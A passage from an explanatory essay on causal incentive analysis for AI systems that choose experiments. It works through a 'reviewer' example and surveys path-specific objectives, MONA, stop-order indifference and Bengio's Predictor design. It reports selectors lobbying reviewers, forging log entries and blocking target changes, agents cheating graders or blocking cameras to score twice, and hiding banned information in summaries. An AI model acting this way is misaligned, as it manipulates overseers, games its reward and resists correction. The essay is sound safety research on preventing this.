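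training method → Predictor 1 → experiments → records → dataset 2 → Predictor 2 → accuracy.

Any influence on the records is a side effect if nobody chooses the training method based on the Predictors' final accuracy. But if developers compare methods over several generations and keep the one that leads to the most accurate Predictors, accuracy becomes a utility node. The diagram then admits an instrumental control incentive on the records, even if every training run follows the rules.

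Such a comparison could even favour uninformative experiments. Suppose developers judge each method by how well its Predictor forecasts the results it helped to collect. When the answer is at even odds, the rough test's result has 1 bit of uncertainty, so even the best possible forecaster will often guess wrong. When the answer is 95% certain, the result of an error-free test has only 0.286 bits. A method that keeps selecting tests of nearly settled questions will therefore look more accurate. Developers can avoid this by evaluating every method on the same data, collected independently of all the methods.

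False records are a further problem. Before training, the 2026 design records most text as a report that somebody made a claim, which leaves open whether the claim is true, but it records direct measurements as facts. In the reviewer example, the coin flip labelled as a precise test result would look like a direct measurement. Storing it as "the log contains a result with this label" would leave open whether the label is correct. Bengio and colleagues recommend quality checks and more cautious predictions where records may be wrong, but they do not analyse attacks in which somebody chooses the data to produce a particular effect.

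### When the scaffold chooses experiments

In the 2026 design, code called the scaffold decides what to ask the Predictor and how to use its answers. Bengio and colleagues state that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They require the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people have audited.

Suppose the scaffold queries the Predictor for how much information each action in the reviewer example would provide over both slots. An honest Predictor gives LOBBY the highest figure, so a scaffold that chooses the action with the highest total will choose LOBBY. Consequence-invariant training has kept the Predictor from having an incentive to influence the result, but the scaffold is a campaign-level selector and has the usual incentives of such a selector. A more accurate Predictor would help it lobby more effectively. However, people can read the scaffold's objective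 in its code, run the graph test on it and change it, which is much harder with an objective that a network has learned in training.

The guardrail is a second check. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. In the reviewer example, this would prevent lobbying only if the designers had defined harm to include manipulating reviewers.

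Small risks can also add up over a campaign. If each of 30 experiments raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09, just below a threshold of 0.1, and the increases added up, a 1% chance of harm would become about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition, which developers must check or assume.

The scaffold also has to choose when several forecasts would each become accurate once announced, as 10%, 60% and 90% would in the bank example. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* recommends that a question-answering system choose its prediction without considering the consequences, and calls such a system "consequence-blind". Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the system would announce a 60% chance of a run. Bengio and colleagues allow the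 scaffold to prefer the safer forecast, which is 10%. Ignoring consequences keeps hidden preferences out of the choice, but an openly stated preference would lead to a much better result here.

### Objections to the approach

Some critics doubt that a system can learn how the world works without acting in it, because different causal models can fit the same observations. Part of this objection is answered by including the results of past experiments in a fixed dataset. But if two theories fit all those results equally well, only a new experiment can distinguish between them. The 2026 design therefore leaves the choice of experiments to people or to a scaffold, and whoever builds that scaffold faces the incentive problems of an experiment selector.

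Another objection is that training for accuracy might produce an agent even if the training signal doesn't depend on consequences. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* doubts this, because developers normally obtain predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by locking an existing agent in a box and asking it for forecasts. The reply is that the model that best predicts the data is likely to choose actions for their results, because such models are more general than collections of simple rules.

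The objection is that accuracy itself might make C large in the safety bound. Consequence-invariance removes the direct signal for dangerous behaviour, but accurate networks and dangerous ones may still have something in common. Bengio and colleagues expect any overlap to be small compared with the rarity of dangerous Predictors. They also acknowledge that a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its verbal output, so its explanations could miss a hidden goal.

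Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that critics also question whether the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They worry that it could arrive too late, given the speed and cost of progress in frontier AI. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would need billions. Bengio answered that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even without a guarantee that any will work.

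Bengio also said in the interview that his earlier presentations had put too much emphasis on systems that are not agents. His next step is to turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the user's goal is to settle a scientific question, the result would be a campaign-level selector with an added safety condition. Bengio believes similar mathematics can provide guarantees for such agents. LawZero says its 2026 safety argument does not cover them by itself and that it is currently researching them.

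## Removing incentives over later experiments

A designer can remove an unwanted incentive by editing the selector's causal influence diagram. Some edits change only the objective, so that the selector plans as if an arrow or node were missing, although what it represents still exists in the laboratory. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) represents such edits by giving each agent two diagrams, called the learning world and the planning world. The learning world shows what really happens, and the agent chooses its actions by solving the planning world. The paper's safety measures are deliberate inaccuracies in the planning world. Other edits change the laboratory itself, for example by moving a decision to an earlier date.

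Most edits have a drawback, because useful preparation often uses the same paths as unwelcome influence. In the reviewer example, the campaign-level selector lobbies, which yields 0.654 bits. A designer would prefer it to calibrate, which yields 0.604 bits.

### Giving later gains less weight

The simplest edit multiplies gain 2 by a weight w between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the campaign-level selector and a weight of 0 the one-step selector. In bits, the scores are:

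- TEST: 0.119 + 0.307w
- CALIBRATE: 0.604w
- LOBBY: 0.654w

The selector runs the test when the weight w is below about 0.34 and lobbies when it is above that. No weight makes it calibrate, because the weight shrinks the values of calibrating and lobbying by the same factor, so lobbying remains more valuable. If lobbying were impossible, the selector would calibrate once w exceeded about 0.40.

A small weight can stop the selector from lobbying, but it does not remove the incentive. At w = 0.1 the selector runs the test. If approval then behaved as it would have after LOBBY, the gain in slot 2 would rise from 0.307 to 0.566 bits and the score by 0.026. The same substitution changes the score at every weight above zero, so approval has an instrumental control incentive at all of these weights. When the selector doesn't lobby, it is only because running the first test scores higher, which depends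 on the test's error rate. If the rough test erred 40% of the time instead of 30%, lobbying would score higher at any weight above about 0.08.

Setting w = 0 removes both the incentive on approval and the welcome calibration. The laboratory still runs slot 2, so the campaign yields 0.426 bits.

In longer campaigns, a designer can use a cut-off instead of a weight. A cut-off counts the next few rewards in full and excludes the rest, whereas a discount gradually reduces the influence of later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues consider a cut-off for MONA, their training method, and warn that a system's behaviour need not improve steadily as the horizon grows. In a small decision problem they constructed, a system that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

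The short-horizon agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead each time. It never starts a project whose reward comes more than N steps later, so its overseers have less to anticipate. Its designers can also worry less about mistakes in how the objective scores the distant future.

A short horizon can make some influence worse, however. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) separate three effects. First, some kinds of influence take more steps than a short-sighted system counts. Second, other kinds are possible within the horizon but don't gain enough to make up for an initial loss. In one example, showing a user conspiracy theories loses 100 points at first and gains 100 points per step once the user believes them, so the total is positive only from the third step. The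 third effect instead encourages influence, because a short horizon leaves out later damage. A recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, while one that looks further avoids it because users would lose trust.

A selector can also make the clickbait mistake. Suppose the rough test is loud and cuts the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.1, and that the laboratory could instead run a quieter version in slot 1 with an error of 0.32. A one-step selector picks the loud test because it yields 0.119 bits, compared with 0.096 for the quiet one. Over both slots, however, the loud test yields 0.271 bits and the quiet one yields 0.412.

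Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of problems, that influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average reward per step. The result does not apply to a selector with a fixed target. The reviewer example contains only 1 bit, so the average gain per slot tends to zero whatever the selector does. This fits the earlier finding that lobbying is no longer better than calibration once the campaign has three later slots.

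### Path-specific objectives

A more selective edit keeps gain 2 and cuts only the route through the reviewer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this edit for "delicate" variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. A reviewer's view is delicate in this sense because the laboratory doesn't want to specify what the reviewer should think, and the selector can change it. One reason the paper gives for leaving a variable out of the objective is a division of roles, as when judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

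The definition builds on Judea Pearl's path-specific effects. Let ā be a baseline action, Z the delicate variables, and Z(ā) the values they would take under the baseline. The score of an action a is

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

the average utility when everything follows from a except Z, which behaves as if the action had been ā. The original definition also subtracts the utility of the baseline action, which doesn't affect the ranking. If later decisions remain, the calculation assumes the policy that the agent currently expects to follow. The selector in the reviewer example would proceed as follows:

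1. The designer lists the reviewer's view as delicate.
2. The designer picks a baseline, here an ordinary test with no lobbying.
3. The selector predicts approval under the baseline, which has probability 0.4.
4. It scores each action with approval held at 0.4 and everything else following from the action.

TEST scores 0.426 bits, CALIBRATE 0.604 and LOBBY 0.357, so the selector chooses CALIBRATE. The edit removes the arrow from the choice to the reviewer's view, which leaves no directed path from the choice to approval. The objective therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's view or on approval. The path from the choice through the rough test's error remains.

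These scores come from a hypothetical laboratory in which lobbying has no effect. In the real laboratory, calibration leaves the chance of approval at 0.4, and the selector gains 0.604 bits. That is 0.050 bits less than the campaign-level selector gains by lobbying, and 0.178 bits more than the one-step selector gains.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that a designer can set the baseline by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable tends to change on its own, or holding the variable at its present value. For a reviewer, these could mean simulating a campaign of routine tests, using a trend in past approvals, or assuming that the reviewer's current view won't change. Whichever method the designer uses, the baseline must not depend on the selector's action, even indirectly. In the reviewer example, no fixed chance of approval below 1 makes lobbying the best choice,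 because lobbying then uses up a slot without any benefit. But a baseline that put the chance of approval above about 0.93 would lead the selector to run the test instead of calibrating.

The score can be difficult to estimate, because an ordinary experiment cannot identify a path-specific effect if some variable affects utility both through a path that the objective keeps and through one that it cuts. The reviewer example has no such variable, because the path to the reviewer separates from the others at the choice. If early results could sway the reviewer, record 1 would be such a variable, because it would affect gain 2 through both the belief and approval. The designer would then need a simulator or further assumptions.

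### What the experiments found

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tested the idea in a very small simulation. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10 points, while an agent with a path-specific objective, which holds the person's position fixed, takes the long way and earns 1.

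They then gave each action a 10% chance of being random. The path-specific agent sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, and its average rose to 1.43. The agent responds to the delicate variable and will use a change that has already happened, but it has no incentive to cause one. A path-specific selector would likewise use a precise test that the reviewer had approved for other reasons.

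The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where context swapping had failed. It treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary population-based training, without meaningful loss of accuracy and with less than 15% added training time. Some drift remained because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

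The method's main limit is that it only removes a reason to influence the variable. The variable is safe only if it is also stable, meaning that actions chosen for other reasons rarely damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt know of no general way to prove stability. Suppose calibration were noisy enough to cut the reviewer's chance of approving from 0.4 to 0.1. The path-specific selector would still score CALIBRATE at 0.604 bits, though choosing it would yield only 0.549, and the score would stay the same however much the noise annoyed the reviewer.

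Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which the only problem is a side effect. A man wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that judges everything by the preferences he would have had without its help pushes him into poetry, and his preferences change as a result. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive to influence him because every optimal policy changes how his preferences develop, but under the narrower definition used here it is a side effect.

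The method can also block influence that a laboratory wants. If the selector could send the reviewer an accurate explanation that raised the chance of approval to 0.9, the explanation would be worth 0.654 bits, but the path-specific score would be 0.357, the same as for lobbying. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat the choice of delicate variables as an ethical decision. Their method also requires a causal graph and some way to observe the delicate variables, which is hard when the variables are people's beliefs.

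### Stop orders

The same edit can protect the decision to continue a campaign. *Human Control* (2023) compares two older proposals for systems that might resist shutdown. Both proposals remove the arrow from the system's first decision to the human instruction.

Utility indifference plans the first decision as if no stop order will come, and pays the system a compensating reward if one does. Causal indifference adds up the system's scores in two hypothetical worlds, one where somebody orders a stop and one where nobody does. In simplified form, it maximises

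E[task reward | do(continue)] + E[reward for stopping | do(stop)].

The system cannot shift weight from one world to the other, so it gains nothing by influencing the order.

The two proposals differ in whether they give a selector reason to prepare for a stop order. Suppose a selector can start an automated run that nobody can interrupt. Under utility indifference, it has no reason to avoid the run, because it plans as though the order will never arrive. Under causal indifference, it loses reward if the order arrives and the run continues. The guarantees for both proposals depend on the assumption that a system indifferent to the stop order will also leave people alert enough to give that order when they should.

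In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the planning world contains a stop button that does nothing when pressed. The agent therefore has no direct reason to guard the button, but it may have an indirect one. If it planned to coerce people, it might predict that threats would work better if they couldn't reach the button. A selector could have a much milder incentive of this kind. If the manager's visits disturbed a sensitive instrument, a selector that planned as if stop orders had no effect might still prefer an experiment that kept the manager out of the room.

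Holding continuation fixed does not remove the selector's incentive to influence the reviewer. If both worlds count equally in the selector's information score, the calculation is the same as for w = 0.5, and the selector still lobbies the reviewer.

### Approval in place of later gain

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") replaces later rewards with an overseer's estimate of each action's future usefulness, which the overseer makes without seeing the results. For a selector, the immediate reward is gain 1, and the overseer estimates what each choice will contribute in slot 2. The selector maximises the sum of gain 1 and this estimate.

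The result depends on which gains the approver counts. Suppose the approver reports the true expected gains, which are 0.307 bits for TEST, 0.604 for CALIBRATE and 0.654 for LOBBY. The totals then match those of the campaign-level selector, which lobbies. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the future value of the action under an optimal policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original rewards. They present this as a sign that the method can perform well. It is also a warning here, because a selector with a short horizon lobbies again if its approver is perfectly informed.

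If the approver gives LOBBY no value, the scores become 0.426 for TEST, 0.604 for calibration and 0 for LOBBY, so the selector calibrates. The approver's estimates don't have to be exact. If the figure for TEST is correct, the selector will still calibrate as long as the approver values calibration at more than 0.426 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Part of its reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training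 had something to improve, and they suspect this affected what it explored.

In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without that information.

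The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The following shares of episodes come from the original project's reference results and a later experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
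|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

For the last row, Heath replaced exact approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended and unintended behaviour. That agent did not cheat, but it rarely did anything useful. An agent that fails at most tasks has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings once. The experiment therefore leaves open whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

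### The approver as a mediator

MONA still leaves the selector a reason to win over the approver, through the path

choice → approver's judgement → approval score.

Suppose the selector writes a short description of each action it proposes, and the approver would reject lobbying but accepts "a briefing for the reviewer" and values it at 0.654 bits. The selector then does best by lobbying and describing it as a briefing. This takes a single step, so the short horizon does not prevent it.

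The path through the laboratory can also return if approval depends on results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The system being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. A laboratory would make the same mistake if its approver waited for slot 2 before rating the choice in slot 1 by the information it had led to.

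They rank six ways of constructing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and rates the result.
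5. The system finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer rates the result.
6. The overseer uses the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

A prediction market is a poor approver for the reviewer example. Traders betting on total information would notice that lobbying works and value it at 0.654 bits, even though nobody had decided that lobbying was acceptable.

Heath names automated experimental design as a future test case, where an overseer who rewards statistically significant results would again encourage false discoveries, but one who checks only that the experiment followed its registered plan may be too strict to allow anything new. A selector would forgo preparation that the approver doesn't understand, such as an unusual calibration whose use becomes clear only later. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss and, in 2025, thought MONA was probably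 unnecessary for the systems of the time.

### Settling later choices in advance

A laboratory can also fix the later experiments before the campaign starts. This deletes the information links from earlier records to later designs, so the selector can no longer influence later designs by shaping the earlier records. The drawback is that later experiments cannot adapt to earlier results.

A selector can still gain from later experiments after the laboratory fixes the rule for choosing them. In the reviewer example, the rule for slot 2 is fixed but depends on approval, so the selector still lobbies. The laboratory needs to settle the approval as well as the rule.

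If the reviewer decides before slot 1 whether the laboratory may use the precise test in slot 2, and the selector sees this decision, lobbying can no longer affect it.

| Reviewer's decision | TEST | CALIBRATE | LOBBY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (probability 0.4) | 0.737 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Refused (probability 0.6) | 0.219 | 0.531 | 0.119 |

The selector runs a test if it has permission and calibrates otherwise, for an average of 0.613 bits. This is slightly better than under the path-specific objective, because the selector knows which test it will have. The change also removes the arrow in the real laboratory, so a noisy calibration can't accidentally spoil the reviewer's decision. But the reviewer can no longer learn from the first results, and the laboratory must ensure that the selector can't influence the reviewer before the campaign either.

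### Planning while the target may change

So far the target has stayed fixed throughout the campaign, but people may want to change it, and a selector may have a reason to stop them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse this problem for agents whose reward function can change while they work.

An ordinary agent, which is paid by whatever reward function is in place at the time, may gain by rewriting that function. Their first remedy, current-reward-function optimisation, is the design described earlier, in which the agent judges all future states by its present function and may therefore have reason to preserve it. That reason comes from the path

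action 1 → reward function 2 → action 2 → later state → reward judged by function 1.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call an agent "TI-considering" if it takes this path into account. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to change plans when the objective changes. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its current reward function. This assumption removes the arrow from reward function 2 to action 2, which removes the agent's reason to resist an update.

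A grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both and collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

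We can add the same problem to the reviewer example. Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of switching slot 2 to a different question, and the selector counts only information about the original question. A new action, BLOCK, uses slot 1 to prevent the switch.

| Choice in slot 1 | Score if the selector considers the switch | Score if it ignores the switch |
|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.272 | 0.426 |
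| CALIBRATE | 0.302 | 0.604 |
| LOBBY | 0.327 | 0.654 |
| BLOCK | 0.357 | 0.357 |

The selector that considers the switch blocks it, while the one that ignores the switch has no reason to. The selector that ignores the switch also does not prepare for the new question. It still lobbies, so a designer would need to combine this edit with another one.

The guarantee for TI-ignoring agents requires the objective to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the laboratory published its selector's target and a funder reacted to it, the selector could have an incentive to influence the target. TI-ignoring agents also don't protect their objective from accidental changes, which is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't recommend one type of agent for every case.

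In one alternative, the agent treats the user's instructions as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. Such an agent can prepare for several possible goals. It also has a reason to obtain more evidence, which is often welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user.

The learning algorithm can determine which type a designer gets. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* found that policies that maximise reward account for later interference with their actions, while Q-learning ignores it. But if the log records the action the agent requested instead of the one that took place, Q-learning treats the interference as part of the environment and learns to plan around it. A laboratory that overrides its selector should therefore log the experiment it actually ran.

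### Choosing a change

Settling access before the campaign is the best place to start when a laboratory can do it, because it changes what can actually happen and doesn't rely on the selector's model. The other changes suit different circumstances, and a designer can combine several of them. The table shows, in bits, the average information the laboratory actually gains about the original question, assuming the question does not change.

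| Design change | What it removes | Result in the reviewer example | Main cost | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | LOBBY, 0.654 | Every incentive remains | The selector may influence everything it can reach |
| Small weight on later gains | Nothing | TEST, 0.426, up to a weight of 0.34; then LOBBY, 0.654 | No calibration at any weight | Another safeguard already covers the reviewer |
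| One-step objective | Gain 2 | TEST, 0.426 | All preparation | Nobody can list the variables that need protection |
| Path-specific objective | Arrow from choice to reviewer's view, in the objective | CALIBRATE, 0.604 | Honest persuasion; side effects remain | The delicate variables are known, stable and possible to model |
| Human approval of each choice | Gain 2, with an approver's estimate in its place | CALIBRATE, 0.604, if the approver recognises and rejects lobbying | Preparation that the approver doesn't understand | People can judge a proposal before seeing results |
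| Permission settled before the campaign | Arrow from choice to reviewer's view, in the laboratory | TEST or CALIBRATE, 0.613 | The reviewer can't use early results | Access doesn't depend on what the campaign finds |
| Later experiments fixed in advance | Links from earlier records to later designs | LOBBY, 0.654 | Adapting to results | The concern is influence on later choices |
| Ignoring stop orders when planning | Arrow from choice to the order, in the objective | LOBBY, 0.654 | May not prepare for a stop | People must be free to end the campaign |
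| Ignoring changes of target when planning | Arrow from the new target to later choices, in the objective | LOBBY, 0.654 | No preparation for the new target | People must be free to change the question |

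## Judging whether the analysis can be trusted

The design changes above help only if the diagram matches the real laboratory and the selector behaves roughly like an optimal policy. A reviewer who receives a finished diagram should check both.

### Missing and reversed arrows

A diagram can fit all the available data and still give the wrong incentives. Everitt and colleagues show this with two pairs of diagrams. The diagrams in one pair, described earlier, differ in which arrow leads to utility. In the other pair, the decision-maker observes X, and the correct diagram has Y causing X, while the wrong one reverses that arrow. Both give the same probabilities under every policy, but only the correct diagram admits a response incentive or value of control on Y.

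It would be easy to make this mistake in the reviewer example, where the reviewer's view and the approval always agree. Suppose somebody who has seen only the laboratory's records draws

choice → approval → reviewer's view,

on the theory that reviewers adjust their opinions to fit decisions they have already made. The records fit this diagram perfectly. But the view no longer has a path to a gain node, so the graph test wrongly rules out an incentive to influence it. A path-specific objective that held only the view fixed would then do nothing, because the selector's model would still let approval respond to lobbying. The selector would lobby for 0.654 bits, as before.

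More data of the same kind would not show which way an arrow points. In the sprinkler example from Kaddour and colleagues, a diagram in which slippery pavement causes rain implies the same statistical independences as the sensible one. To find the direction, you have to change something. For example, the laboratory could assign requests at random to reviewers with different views and see whether approvals change. Anyone can check the arrows inside the software by reading the code that calculates the score, so people reviewing the diagram would do better to spend their time on arrows that involve people and equipment.

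Logs can sometimes show that a diagram is missing an arrow. The reviewer diagram has no arrow from the first record to the reviewer, so after TEST, the first result and the approval should be unrelated. Suppose the logs show that the reviewer approves 60% of the time after a "yes" and 20% after a "no". The average approval rate is still 40%, and because the example is symmetric, TEST still yields 0.426 bits, so comparing predicted scores with real ones would not reveal the problem. But a selector that could edit the log would have a reason to write "yes", and the diagram would not show this path.

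An arrow that no selector has used yet leaves no trace in the records. If the selector has permission to edit the log but never has, the data look the same as if it had no permission. Analysts can check for such arrows by listing everything the selector can write to, send or switch off, and drawing an arrow for each item unless something physically prevents the effect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. In some, systems broke constraints that their developers had thought unbreakable. The collection consists of memorable cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it is a good reason to distrust a diagram that omits an arrow only because nobody can imagine the effect.

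### Paths that carry almost nothing

The graph test does not distinguish a strong effect from a negligible one. Suppose lobbying raised the chance of approval from 0.4 to only 0.41. The diagram would be the same, but lobbying would yield 0.363 bits, so the selector would choose to calibrate instead, which would yield 0.604 bits. Approval would still have an instrumental control incentive, since giving it the value it would have had after LOBBY would change the score. That change would be less than 0.002 bits, whereas the effect on approval contributed 0.297 bits in the original example.

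A reviewer should ask for the size of each effect, in the same units as the objective. Everitt and colleagues identify the quantity to calculate as Pearl's natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect on utility that passes through one variable.

Whether the effect matters depends on its size and on the gap between the best option and the next best. An effect of 0.002 bits can change the choice when two experiments are nearly tied, while a much larger effect may leave it the same. The analysis should therefore also report the gap, which is 0.050 bits in the reviewer example.

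### Links that change during a campaign

A diagram assumes that the same causal links hold throughout. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that changing relationships are hard to represent in causal diagrams. Laboratories often change these relationships by updating software, replacing staff or granting new permissions.

Suppose the log is protected in slot 1, but a software update before slot 2 lets the selector write its own entry. The selector always labels this entry a precise test and reports a result that confirms what the laboratory already believes. If the scoring model accepts these entries, CALIBRATE and LOBBY each total 0.714 bits and TEST totals 0.847, because a real first result makes a false confirmation more convincing. A selector that foresees the update therefore runs a real test first. Anyone relying on the old diagram, which predicted lobbying, would see this as an improvement.

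The simplest check is to date the diagram and compare it with the laboratory's change log. If a change is foreseeable, the diagram should include a node for it, such as "log is writable", with an arrow to the record. If the selector can influence that node, for example by requesting the update, the node becomes a mediator.

Benthall and Lujan extend causal decision models to recurring processes, such as long campaigns, in which the state at the end of one round feeds into the next. These models can also include how the system forms its memory and how much weight it gives to later rounds, both of which may change during the campaign. The proofs of the graph tests don't cover these or their other models, so the recurring models are more useful for simulating a campaign than for ruling out incentives.

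### Incentives, intentions and side effects

Intention is a stricter concept than an instrumental control incentive. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be at least as good with that outcome guaranteed. For example, Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow, intends the growth because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

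An action can have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, and would keep the money if only one of these benefits were guaranteed. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, but only if no smaller set would do, which excludes incidental results such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

In the reviewer example, the selector lobbies for 0.654 bits. The two definitions ask different questions about that choice:

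| Variable | Instrumental control incentive | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes. If approval behaved as it would after CALIBRATE, lobbying would yield 0.357 bits. | Yes. If approval were as likely after CALIBRATE as after LOBBY, calibrating would yield 0.695 bits, more than lobbying. |
| Error of the rough test | Yes. If the error were what it would be after CALIBRATE, lobbying would yield 0.695 bits. | No. If the error stayed at 0.3 whatever the selector did, calibrating would yield 0.357 bits and testing 0.426, both less than lobbying. |
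| The reviewer's other work, which lobbying delays | No. It has no path to a gain node. | No, for the same reason. |

The incentive on the rough test's error reflects an opportunity that the selector did not take. The selector does not lobby for the instrument to be left uncalibrated.

Intention also depends on the particular case. Suppose any reviewer who would approve without lobbying would also approve after it. Then 40% would approve anyway, 50% only after lobbying, and 10% never. The selector intends approval only from the 50% who would approve because of the lobbying. It doesn't intend the 10% to refuse, just as a surgeon who attempts a risky operation doesn't intend the patient's death.

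As the last row of the table shows, a variable with no incentive on it can still be changed for the worse. In an example from the paper, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, which he did not intend. The law sometimes counts near-certain side effects as intended, but the paper's definition deliberately excludes them.

An analyst can find side effects by listing every variable that is downstream of the decision but has no path to utility, then estimating how the selector's preferred experiments affect each one. For the one-step selector, these include the reviewer's view, the approval and the later accuracy of the rough test. The graph test found no incentives for these variables, so a reviewer who reads "no incentive" as "no effect" will skip them.

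### Trained selectors

The tests describe optimal policies, but a trained selector may not be optimal for its stated objective, and it may have learned something that matched the objective only during training.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it still ran to the right-hand end. By the paper's test, the agent did not intend to get the coin, because guaranteeing the coin did not change its behavior. Agents trained with coins in many different places did learn to pursue the coin.

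Something similar could happen to a campaign-level selector that has trained only in laboratories where the precise test works. Suppose it moves to a laboratory where that test is broken and the rough test is always used. Calibrating then yields 0.531 bits, running the rough test twice yields 0.219 and lobbying yields 0.119. The optimal policy is to calibrate, but a selector that has learned to seek approval for its own sake would still lobby, and a diagram of its stated objective would not predict this. Evaluators can check for this by trying the selector in settings where the suspected mediator no longer helps the score.

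The paper proves that this kind of behavioural test agrees with the formal definition of intention only if the system would be optimal under every such change and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain. A change made through the prompt can also affect more than the outcome it is meant to fix. In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated dangerous instructions from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Naming the explosive may have alerted the model to what it was translating, so the refusal doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Similarly, telling a selector that "approval is guaranteed" might also alert it that somebody is testing it.

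A selector may also ignore an incentive. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls causal incentive analysis descriptive and argues that an incentive has no effect unless the agent's policy uses it. In 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the agents completed their tasks, but changing the resources they received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%. The experiment measured task success, not tampering, but it is a reason to doubt design changes made only in the prompt, such as trying to make a language model a one-step selector by telling it that only the next experiment counts.

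### Evidence from research agents

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) offers some evidence about what happens when an experimenter can access its own measurements. It studies AI agents that run machine-learning experiments and can read and modify the code that scores their work. These agents often cheat with a program of several steps rather than a single suspicious action. A laboratory might count that entire program as one experiment, and a one-step objective would then do nothing to discourage it.

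*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) examines an outer loop that repeatedly rewrites an agent's supporting software and selects versions by a numerical grade. Such a loop could favour agents that inflate their scores. The researchers measured cheating on a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics processors:

| Agent | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
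| Later descendant | 39% |
| Latest descendant | 32% |
| Human-designed comparison | 39% |

Cheating became less common even though the grade never measured it, and the researchers could not identify which rewrites reduced it. The result shows why finding that a diagram admits an incentive is not enough to predict what an agent will do. It offers little reassurance about the agents, since even the latest version cheated about a third of the time.

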